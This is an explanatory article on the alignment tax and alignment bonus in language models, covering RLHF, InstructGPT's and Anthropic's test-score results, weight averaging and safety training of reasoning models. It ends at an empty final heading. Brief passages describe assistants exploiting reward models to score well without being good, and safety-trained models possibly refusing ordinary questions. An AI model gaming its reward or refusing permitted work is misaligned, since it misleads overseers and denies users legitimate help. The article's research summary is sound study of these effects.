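# Does aligning language models cost capability? The evidence for an alignment tax and an alignment bonus

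## The claim being tested and how the cost is measured

AI researchers call a system aligned when it acts as the people responsible for it intend. An alignment tax is any extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. In the entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, this cost includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If alignment destroys everything useful about a system, developers must choose between an unaligned system and none at all. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

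Most of the evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that alignment training had lowered some of their models' test scores. A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it had raised the scores of their larger models, an effect they called an alignment bonus. How much the two results conflict depends partly on what each team measured and what it compared the scores with. The older worry about alignment concerned time rather than test scores.

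### A claim about development time

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, presented that worry as a proposition for readers to vote on. He published the page, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), on 22 February 2017 on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment.

The proposition compares two projects with the same ideas about how to build advanced AI and similar computing resources. One tries to build an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that, in the ordinary case, the careful project will need at least 50% more serial time (time from start to finish) than the reckless one, or two years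 more, whichever is less. The 50% threshold applies if the reckless project takes less than four years, and the two-year threshold applies if it takes longer. For the claim to hold, the careful project must take at least three years if the reckless one takes two, and at least twelve if the reckless one takes ten. The 25% figure makes the claim bolder, because even a careful project that fails nearly three times in four is supposed to need this much extra time.

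Yudkowsky was writing for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, somebody has to do separate work to instill them. He expected that work to include extra components, such as a second AI, trained on different data, that inspects the first. He also expected longer and deeper testing, and slower approval of each change. Finally, he expected the careful team to give up fast solutions that its rival could use, such as putting an enormous neural network into a part of the system that people need to understand.

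The rest of his case is analogy. He argued that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, probably spent far more than 50% extra time on each function. As far as he knew, a strong demand for any kind of safety normally adds at least 50% to development time, and so does a demand that a system work the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand. An aligned AI would have to meet several such demands at once. These claims rest on engineering experience and judgement. The page contains no data on how long AI projects took, and little such data could have been collected in 2017.

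On the page, Yudkowsky distinguished an AI with "real value alignment" from one that its makers have merely "reinforcement-trained to 'obey orders'". The distinction matters for the later experiments because language models' training is closer to the second description.

### Time, money and performance

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, divided the costs of alignment into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss in some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time needed to turn a freshly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

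Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn a similar distinction between competing on performance, on cost and on date. Yudkowsky's claim is about date. Kokotajlo shows why the distinction matters with a scenario in which AI improves explosively once it passes some threshold inside a single laboratory. In that scenario, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

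Leike wrote that OpenAI's alignment pipeline for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took about nine months, and that the team could by then produce a fairly good model in three. He roughly guessed that the whole development tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's own development cost. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the final alignment runs of their largest model used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of computing power, together under 2% of the 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. If Leike's guess is right, most of the expense was for people and infrastructure.

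The nine months are a rough measure of the quantity Yudkowsky had in mind. They amount to at least 50% extra time only if the unaligned model took eighteen months or less to build, and the result was not an aligned superintelligence. Leike warned against reading much into the fall to three months, because he expected today's techniques to stop working on more capable models.

Most experiments measure only performance, by giving a model the same tests before and after alignment training. These results can't settle a claim about time, since a model could lose nothing on any test and still have reached its users two years late. The performance tax matters because of competition. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid one because it gives people an incentive to use unaligned but more capable models. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers,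 but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they compete with nobody.

He also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it answers, to get back to the old score. The model can use that power to generate several answers, of which the best is kept. If every task needs two samples instead of one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. If 90% of tasks still need one sample and 10% need four, average use rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case because it counts all four samples on the hard tasks, although the unaligned model needs one of them anyway.) This measure assumes that extra samples restore the score and that someone can tell which answer is best, and on many tasks neither is certain.

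### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It has learned a great deal from its training data, but it has not been trained to answer questions. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), such a model may respond to a user's question by repeating it, adding further questions, or supplying background instead of an answer.

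Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps that became a template for the field.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 further on them. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. The team then trained a separate model to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number, the reward. The difference between two answers' rewards gives the predicted odds that a person prefers one to the other. Equal rewards mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
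3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the assistant to score higher.

The third step has a known hazard. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and an assistant that pursues its score too hard will find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. For a prompt x and an answer y, the assistant in training received

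r(x, y) − β · log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ],

where r is the reward model's score and the two π terms are the probabilities that the assistant in training and the SFT model give to that answer. An answer that has become much more likely than it was after step one costs reward, and β sets how much. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai and colleagues used a simpler version without the human-written demonstrations, and called their reward model a preference model.

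What the assistant learns depends on what the people giving feedback look for. The usual summary of these criteria is "helpful, honest, and harmless", from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses its uncertainty and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

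These aims conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful. Bai and colleagues collected separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. OpenAI mostly avoided this conflict. Its contractors put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and it didn't give InstructGPT the kind of refusal training Anthropic used. "Alignment" therefore means slightly different training in the two best-known studies of the alignment tax.

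### Tests with and without worked examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set the standard terms for how many solved examples a test prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. The model itself is the same in all three tests, so any improvement comes from the prompt.

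The improvement can be large. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The model presumably had the same knowledge of trivia each time, so the examples improved elicitation, meaning that they got it to show an ability it already had. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction what form the answer should take.

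The choice between zero-shot and few-shot tests matters because alignment training teaches a model, among other things, to work from an instruction without examples. This directly helps the aligned model on zero-shot tests, but the examples in a few-shot prompt give the base model much of the same help. Bai and colleagues reported a bonus for their larger models in zero-shot tests, while in few-shot tests the aligned and base models scored about the same.

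### The measured tax and what it is measured against

Experiments measure the alignment tax as a model's score before alignment minus its score after, the definition used in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A fall from 70 to 66 is a tax of 4, and a rise from 70 to 73 is a tax of −3, or a bonus of 3.

Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, so a tax appears as a negative number. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports changes of −0.55, −3.52 and −30.16 on three tasks after one course of preference training. The smallest change could not be distinguished from zero, and the largest, on a task named "router", was catastrophic. The average tax is about 11, which is not close to any of the three results, so a single figure for the alignment tax can be misleading.

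The harder choice is which model to use as the "before", because comparisons with different models can all be correct but measure different things. In an invented example, a raw base model scores 60 on a test, and the same model with a well-designed prompt scores 68. A version trained only to be helpful scores 70, and the finished assistant, which has also learned to refuse harmful requests, scores 66. Compared with the raw base model, alignment raised the score by 6 points, which is an alignment bonus. It lowered the score by 2 points compared with the well-prompted model and by 4 compared with the helpful-only version, which is an alignment tax in both cases.

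Comparing the assistant with the raw base model shows what a user gains or loses by switching without any special effort, but it credits alignment with everything that makes the model usable. A well-prompted base model is a stronger baseline. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt only 71% of the time. These are judgements of quality, not test scores, but they show how much a prompt can narrow an assistant's advantage.

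Prompting does not always close the gap. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested a fixed prompt with three worked examples on several base models and found that they still lagged behind their instruction-tuned versions. *RIDE* (2025) found that one small base model, Mistral-7B, did better with carefully restyled examples than its tuned version. It is also not obvious what an equal test would be. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the base models three examples and the tuned models none, because base models do not reliably follow instructions without examples. Each model then works in its natural format, but the measured gap includes the effect of the difference in format.

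Such choices can change the result considerably. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of 16 models. For Llama3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tax was 3.9 points with eight worked examples and 32.7 with none. On Math-500, a harder set, the same pair of models showed a bonus of 7.2 points. Switching to a different automatic grader reduced Qwen3-14B's tax on Math-500 from 10.8 points to 0.8.

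The zero-shot figure doesn't fit Anthropic's pattern, but a difference in sampling methods may account for some of the 32.7 points. Munjal and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The base models used a method that explores different opening words, while the tuned models used ordinary repeated sampling.

Comparing a safety-trained model with a helpful-only baseline mostly isolates the effect of learning to refuse or to answer cautiously, because both models have learned to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues trained models of both kinds. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI built a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related questions and refusals from the training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query.

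A paper's definition doesn't always make clear which baseline its experiments use. The formula from Sun and colleagues starts from a pretrained model, which suggests a raw base model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models had already been through instruction training, so any bonus from that training is included in the "before" score and can't show up as a gain.

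## How alignment training lowers test scores, and how the loss is repaired

A language model stores all its skills in the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning changes those weights in whatever way raises the reward. If the training prompts never ask for a translation, nothing penalizes a change that raises the reward slightly but damages the model's French, and such changes add up over thousands of updates. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can happen whenever the reward depends on only some of the model's skills, even if behaving well doesn't conflict with knowing French.

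InstructGPT's training prompts were narrow in this way. Ouyang and colleagues took most of them from customers of OpenAI's API. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts asked for open-ended writing and 11.2% for brainstorming, but only 2.6% asked questions about a text supplied with the prompt. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. If forgetting causes the loss, scores on reading comprehension and translation should both fall.

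### What InstructGPT lost

The table gives scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, or weights. PPO is the model after ordinary RLHF, and PPO-ptx is a version with a repair explained below. DROP and SQuADv2 test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions also require counting or comparison. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the ending that best continues a short text. F1 and BLEU measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

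| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

Some of these losses are large. The 175B PPO model scored 51.95 on SQuADv2, below the 58.86 of a 1.3B GPT-3 with no alignment training. But few-shot accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, rose from 61.4% to 71.1%, and accuracy at judging the sentiment of a text stayed at 94.4%.

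PPO lowered few-shot scores on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation by the most points in OpenAI's 175B model, whereas Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models gained. But OpenAI's 6B model lost less than its 1.3B model on all three tests, so the losses didn't grow steadily with model size.

### Mixing the old text back in

The repair adds a second goal to the training. PPO-ptx maximises

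E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π_RL(z) ].

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the assistant's answers y. It contains the reward r and the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF, with β set to 0.02. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text, and log π_RL(z) is higher when the assistant assigns a passage a higher probability. This second term is the base model's original training objective, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8. If γ is zero, the method becomes plain PPO.

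Plain PPO lowered the few-shot DROP score from 35.27 to 27.78, a loss of 7.49 points. Adding the pretraining mix raised the score to 33.34, which recovered about three quarters of the loss and left an alignment tax of 1.93 points. The mix also recovered about three quarters of the loss on translation, and it brought the SQuADv2 and HellaSwag scores slightly above GPT-3's. The team tuned γ using DROP and SQuADv2, so translation and HellaSwag are fairer tests of the method.

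On DROP without worked examples, PPO lowered the score by 14.45 points, and the mix recovered only 2.15 of them. Reinforcement learning may not have caused most of that loss, because a model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored only 15.79. That model differs somewhat from the PPO models' starting point, which went through the human demonstrations twice rather than 16 times. With worked examples, the same fine-tuned model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3, so it could still do the task.

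Part of the zero-shot loss therefore probably comes from how answers are formatted. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". An assistant that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only 3 of its 12 words match the reference, so its F1 by simple word overlap is 40 out of 100.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, strengthening the KL penalty already in the formula. They tested this on the 1.3B model, without the pretraining mix and with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward dropped significantly. A possible reason is that the penalty compares the assistant with GPT-3 only on customers' prompts and the assistant's answers to them. The assistant can stay close to GPT-3 on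 those and still drift on reading tests and French, which hardly occur in that data. The pretraining term, by contrast, uses a sample of all GPT-3's training data.

The team used eight pretraining examples for every practice answer, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's fit to the pretraining text often worsened during training. With 32, people rated the answers higher in early tests, but training took several times as long. People liked the answers about as much with the pretraining examples as without them.

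Mixing in pretraining text can also bring back faults the model learned from it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the 175B model gave true and informative answers 75.2% of the time with plain PPO and 68.9% with the mix, against 25.1% for GPT-3. The automatic grading behind these figures overstated PPO's gains. The mix also didn't fully prevent forgetting. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below.

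### Averaging the weights

Developers who fine-tune another developer's model often can't replay its original training text because it is unpublished. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied repairs that need only the model. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, and then aligned it in rounds. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and training continued on the chosen answers. Lin and colleagues measured the tax against the instruction-tuned model, so their results show only the capability lost during the later preference training.

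As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily. Common-sense question answering scores improved at first, then fell too. This suggests that a little alignment training can help a skill that more of it harms, and that a study that tests only the finished model would miss the gain.

The repair that worked best was to average the weights from before and after RLHF. In its refined form, the method splits the network into groups of layers and gives each group its own ratio:

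θ_k(new) = α_k · θ_k(after) + (1 − α_k) · θ_k(before).

θ_k stands for the weights in group k, and the ratio α_k runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the aligned one). Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups, each with its own ratio. They fixed the average of the three ratios and then looked for the values that made the aligned model's best answers most probable. Using six or nine groups raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

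The layers nearest the input mattered most, and averaging only those improved both the reward and the older skills. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers do work that every task shares, such as representing words, and that two versions of the same layer can rely on different clues. An average that uses both sets is less likely to fail. Their proof covers a much simplified one-layer classifier, so it supports this explanation for real language models only by analogy.

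On OpenLLaMA-3B, plain averaging with one ratio for the whole network kept more of the old skills at a given reward than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalising weight changes. Using separate ratios for different parts of the network worked better still. Averaging also did much better than a stronger KL penalty, consistent with OpenAI's experience.

The comparison with replayed text was closer. Replay scored higher on reading comprehension and lower on common sense and translation. Even at four times the 400 million tokens (word pieces) of alignment data, the replayed text was only about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens OpenLLaMA was trained on. (Lin and colleagues give 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million.) A sample that small may contain very few examples of some skills.

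The gains on larger models were small. For Zephyr-7B-β, an aligned version of Mistral-7B, layer-by-layer averaging changed the scores as follows:

- reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93;
- translation rose from 36.55 to 37.23;
- common sense rose from 66.34 to 66.55;
- the rate at which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to a strong reference rose from 8.10% to 9.32%.

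Encouragingly, nothing got worse, including the measure of alignment. But the comparison omits the model's scores from before preference training, so it doesn't show what share of the tax was removed by averaging. Lin and colleagues say their method has not eliminated the tax.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and may then train them again to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this safety training affects reasoning. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from the ordinary assistant Qwen-32B-Instruct. They used supervised fine-tuning, with five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

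They compared two kinds of training example. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, every harmful question is followed by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In SafeChain, a long, varied chain of thought leads to the refusal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500, and the percentage of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

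| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Each stage of training undid some of the gains from the stage before. Reasoning training raised the average score by almost 23 points but undid much of the assistant's earlier safety training. DirectRefusal, which took ten minutes of training on eight processors, then made the model very safe but lowered the average by 30.91 points, leaving it worse on all three tests than the assistant had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7.09 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of harmful questions.

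The DirectRefusal examples don't reward long reasoning, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early. It may also have started to refuse ordinary questions. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these explanations from a real loss of ability.

The effect of safety training on test scores varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built on Qwen, by 8.08 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.01 points on the same test, though its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's chains of thought came from a related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing.

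### Reducing the safety tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a method on that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, the model rewrites each example's chain of thought and answer in its own words. A filter restores the original text if the rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it. Training then proceeds as before.

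The team tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

| Safety dataset | Ordinary training | With rewritten examples | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |

Rewriting recovered about 77% of the loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. The model stayed about as safe as after ordinary training, except with DirectRefusal, where its average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. Reasoning improved as Xie and colleagues increased the share of rewritten examples. This fits their explanation, although rewriting may also change the length of the chains of thought.

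The averages are a rough measure of reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% even before safety training, half the 57.4% scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant. The tests cut off every response at 5,000 tokens, so a model that thinks at length may not have reached its answer. If so, some of the measured gains and losses come from response length.

Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten safety examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. The model could apparently already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and training only had to elicit the refusal. A developer who uses a thousand examples for that purpose may be changing the weights much more than necessary.

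Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training algorithm instead of the examples. Their method uses reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step it computes two gradients, which are lists of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust every weight. One gradient, g_s, serves safety and the other, g_r, serves reasoning. If they point in broadly compatible directions, the method leaves them alone. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

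g_s(new) = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] · g_r.

In a model with only two weights, the reasoning gradient might be g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s = (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. The formula changes the safety gradient to (−3, 4) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 4), which no longer works against reasoning and keeps four fifths of its original length. When conflicts are severe, this correction can remove most of the safety signal, so the method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety.

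Sun, Liu and colleagues report that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee is narrower. It holds for small steps and covers only skills that the reasoning problems exercise, mainly mathematics, code and questions with checkable answers, so a model could still lose other skills, such as French. An earlier warm-up stage uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning without the correction.

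The definition of the tax also makes zero easier to reach, because it counts only a fall below the original model's reasoning score. But the training includes new reasoning practice. If that practice added five points and safety training removed three, the model would finish two points above its original score and the tax would be recorded as zero, even though the model would score three points lower than one given only the practice.

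### From small open models to frontier ones

Experiments on open models are good evidence that forgetting happens and that the choice of training examples affects how much is forgotten. Researchers can run one training stage at a time, change a single factor and measure the result, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. Forgetting isn't limited to small models, since it also occurred in the 175B InstructGPT, which was among the largest language models of its day.

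The size of the tax is much harder to generalize. Huang and colleagues describe their two stages as a simplified version of how DeepSeek built its R1 model. DeepSeek's second stage, however, used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning along with helpfulness and harmlessness. Training only on refusals leaves out the practice that would protect older skills, so the measured loss is probably larger than a careful developer would see. Huang and colleagues say their results may not extend to safety training by reinforcement learning.

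Their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also high, at about five times the one Ouyang and colleagues used to fine-tune their 6B model. Xie and colleagues used the same high rate. This choice may explain some of the damage and some of the apparent success in repairing it.

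## How alignment training raises test scores in larger models

In 2021 Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax of a method that doesn't change a model's weights and so can't make it forget anything. They put the same 4,600-word prompt in front of every request. It contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers had written it quickly, before the team had built any tests. The team tried the prompt on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (13M to 52B).

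### A prompt as a mild form of alignment

For coding, the team used versions of the models with extra training on Python. HumanEval gives a model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, then runs the code the model writes. The team used QuixBugs, originally a set of faulty programs to repair, as a test of the same kind. On both, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. Askell and colleagues presumed that the prompt confused the small models.

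On Lambada, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. This tax is small compared with the effect of changing the test's layout, which is an arbitrary choice by the tester.

A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time the model answers. To avoid this, the team introduced context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the weights. The training minimises

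L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

C is the prompt, X is a passage from a large body of text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy in training. D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how far one set of predictions is from another, and is zero when they agree. The original model predicts each next word of the passage with the prompt placed before the passage. The copy receives only the passage and learns to make the same predictions. If it succeeds, it behaves as if the prompt were always there.

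Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt has a different effect from context distillation. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, and context distillation would train it to make that prediction without the list. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes more likely to predict similar lists, but it won't start a new text with 64.

The distilled models also showed a small alignment tax on Lambada, and people chose the prompted models over them about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues warned that their results did not mean stronger alignment methods would avoid a tax. Anthropic next tested RLHF, a stronger method.

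### The bonus in Anthropic's RLHF models

Bai and colleagues used RLHF to train context-distilled models to be helpful and harmless. They then averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard sets of ARC (school science questions), Lambada and TriviaQA.

Without worked examples, the small RLHF models scored below the same models without RLHF, while the 13B and 52B RLHF models scored above theirs. With worked examples, the larger RLHF models only matched the versions without RLHF. The exception was TriviaQA, where RLHF didn't help even the larger models. The tax became a bonus at about 10 billion parameters, so studying only small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

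The experiment's design may explain some of this pattern. The preference models were trained on human comparisons of answers mostly from 52B models, and small models write differently. Training was also often unstable for small models. The team listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice prompts, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Another laboratory might find the crossover at a different model size.

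The RLHF models were worse than the baseline at predicting the text of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. Predicting text was the base model's original task, and the seven tests don't measure it. The RLHF models were better than the baseline, though, at telling popular answers from unpopular ones.

### Elicitation or new ability

The larger models with RLHF lost their lead over those without it when both were shown worked examples. This suggests that RLHF, like the examples, mainly drew out abilities the models already had, since they should have kept their lead if RLHF had taught them new facts or skills.

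The coding results support the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues applied the usual RLHF, with almost no code in the feedback, to models that had extra training on Python. HumanEval scores fell for small models and rose for large ones. Conversations about other subjects probably didn't teach the large models to program, but they may have taught them to follow a description more closely, which is how the team explains the result.

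The researchers worried that the result depended on how they sampled the answers. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so the amount of randomness that works well for one model may lower the other's score. For the 52B models, they therefore tried ten combinations of two sampling settings and kept the best for each model. They repeated this with between 1 and 100 attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The RLHF model scored higher at every number of attempts they tested.

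The RLHF model's lead at 100 attempts is some evidence that RLHF added new ability. If RLHF had only made the model more likely to give its best answer first, the base model should have caught up when it had many chances. But the team also gave the base code model a version of the long prompt with a couple of coding examples, and at many attempt counts this improved its score more than RLHF did. The base model could evidently already write the programs when given the right prompt.

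Bai and colleagues offered a more theoretical argument based on how far RLHF moves a model. During much of their training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to √D_KL, where D_KL measures how far the assistant's answers had drifted from those of the initial model. Small changes to the model should produce this relation, because a shift of size δ raises the reward in proportion to δ and the KL divergence in proportion to δ². They speculated that while this relation holds, RLHF may only be making some existing behaviours more common, and described the question of whether RLHF teaches new skills as "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

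*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 research plan from Google DeepMind, likewise cites evidence that training after the base model stage has a fairly shallow effect. Elicitation seems to explain most of Anthropic's bonus, but the bonus is still useful, because most users don't write a prompt with 14 sample conversations and get little use from an ability the model rarely shows.

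RLHF didn't elicit everything Anthropic's models could do. A fully helpful assistant should do as well from an instruction as an unaligned model does from worked examples, and these models were far from that. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap between the base model's score with no examples and its score with 50. RLHF gave the code models no advantage when the prompt contained faulty code.

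### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about size

OpenAI's 175B model lost many points on reading comprehension and translation after plain PPO, although it was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest assistant | 175B | 52B |
| Largest reward model | 6B | 52B |
| Training before RLHF | Answers written by people | Context distillation |
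| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Largely absent | Included |
| Largest losses | Reading comprehension, translation | TriviaQA, among the larger models |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. None of Anthropic's seven tests involves translation or answering questions about a supplied text in the model's own words, the tasks on which OpenAI's largest model lost the most. In most of Anthropic's tests, the model picks an answer from a list. TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer, is the test on which the larger models failed to improve. Part of the reason may be how the models worded their answers, as with OpenAI's DROP scores.

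Both studies used HellaSwag, and their results on it are much closer. With worked examples, OpenAI's largest model lost only 3.2 points after plain PPO. Anthropic's larger models gained without examples, and with examples their average score across all seven tests stayed level.

The size of the reward model may also matter. OpenAI trained a 175B assistant against a reward model with at most 6B parameters. Bai and colleagues found that small preference models are easier to exploit. Assistants trained against them eventually did badly when a 52B preference model judged their answers. OpenAI's largest assistant may have exploited its reward model in this way, but it is conjecture that this would also damage its French.

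Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained its models with context distillation, and half the text in that stage came from the original pretraining data. The models therefore kept training on their original task while learning to act as assistants. This might have protected older skills, as OpenAI's pretraining mix did, but Anthropic used no such mix during reinforcement learning.

Two of the differences in the table can't explain why OpenAI's losses were larger than Anthropic's, because both should have had the opposite effect. OpenAI's KL penalty had 20 times the weight of Anthropic's, which should have kept its assistant closer to the starting model. And Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, which should have increased their losses.

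Bai and colleagues explained their own trend more simply, pointing to earlier findings that larger models forget less when they learn something new. That fits Anthropic's results but doesn't explain the heavy losses of OpenAI's 175B model. Finding the cause would require changing one part of the training at a time, which neither team did. The two teams' results on size also conflict less than they seem to, since only one of OpenAI's three models was above Anthropic's crossover point of about 10B.

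### The cost of learning to refuse

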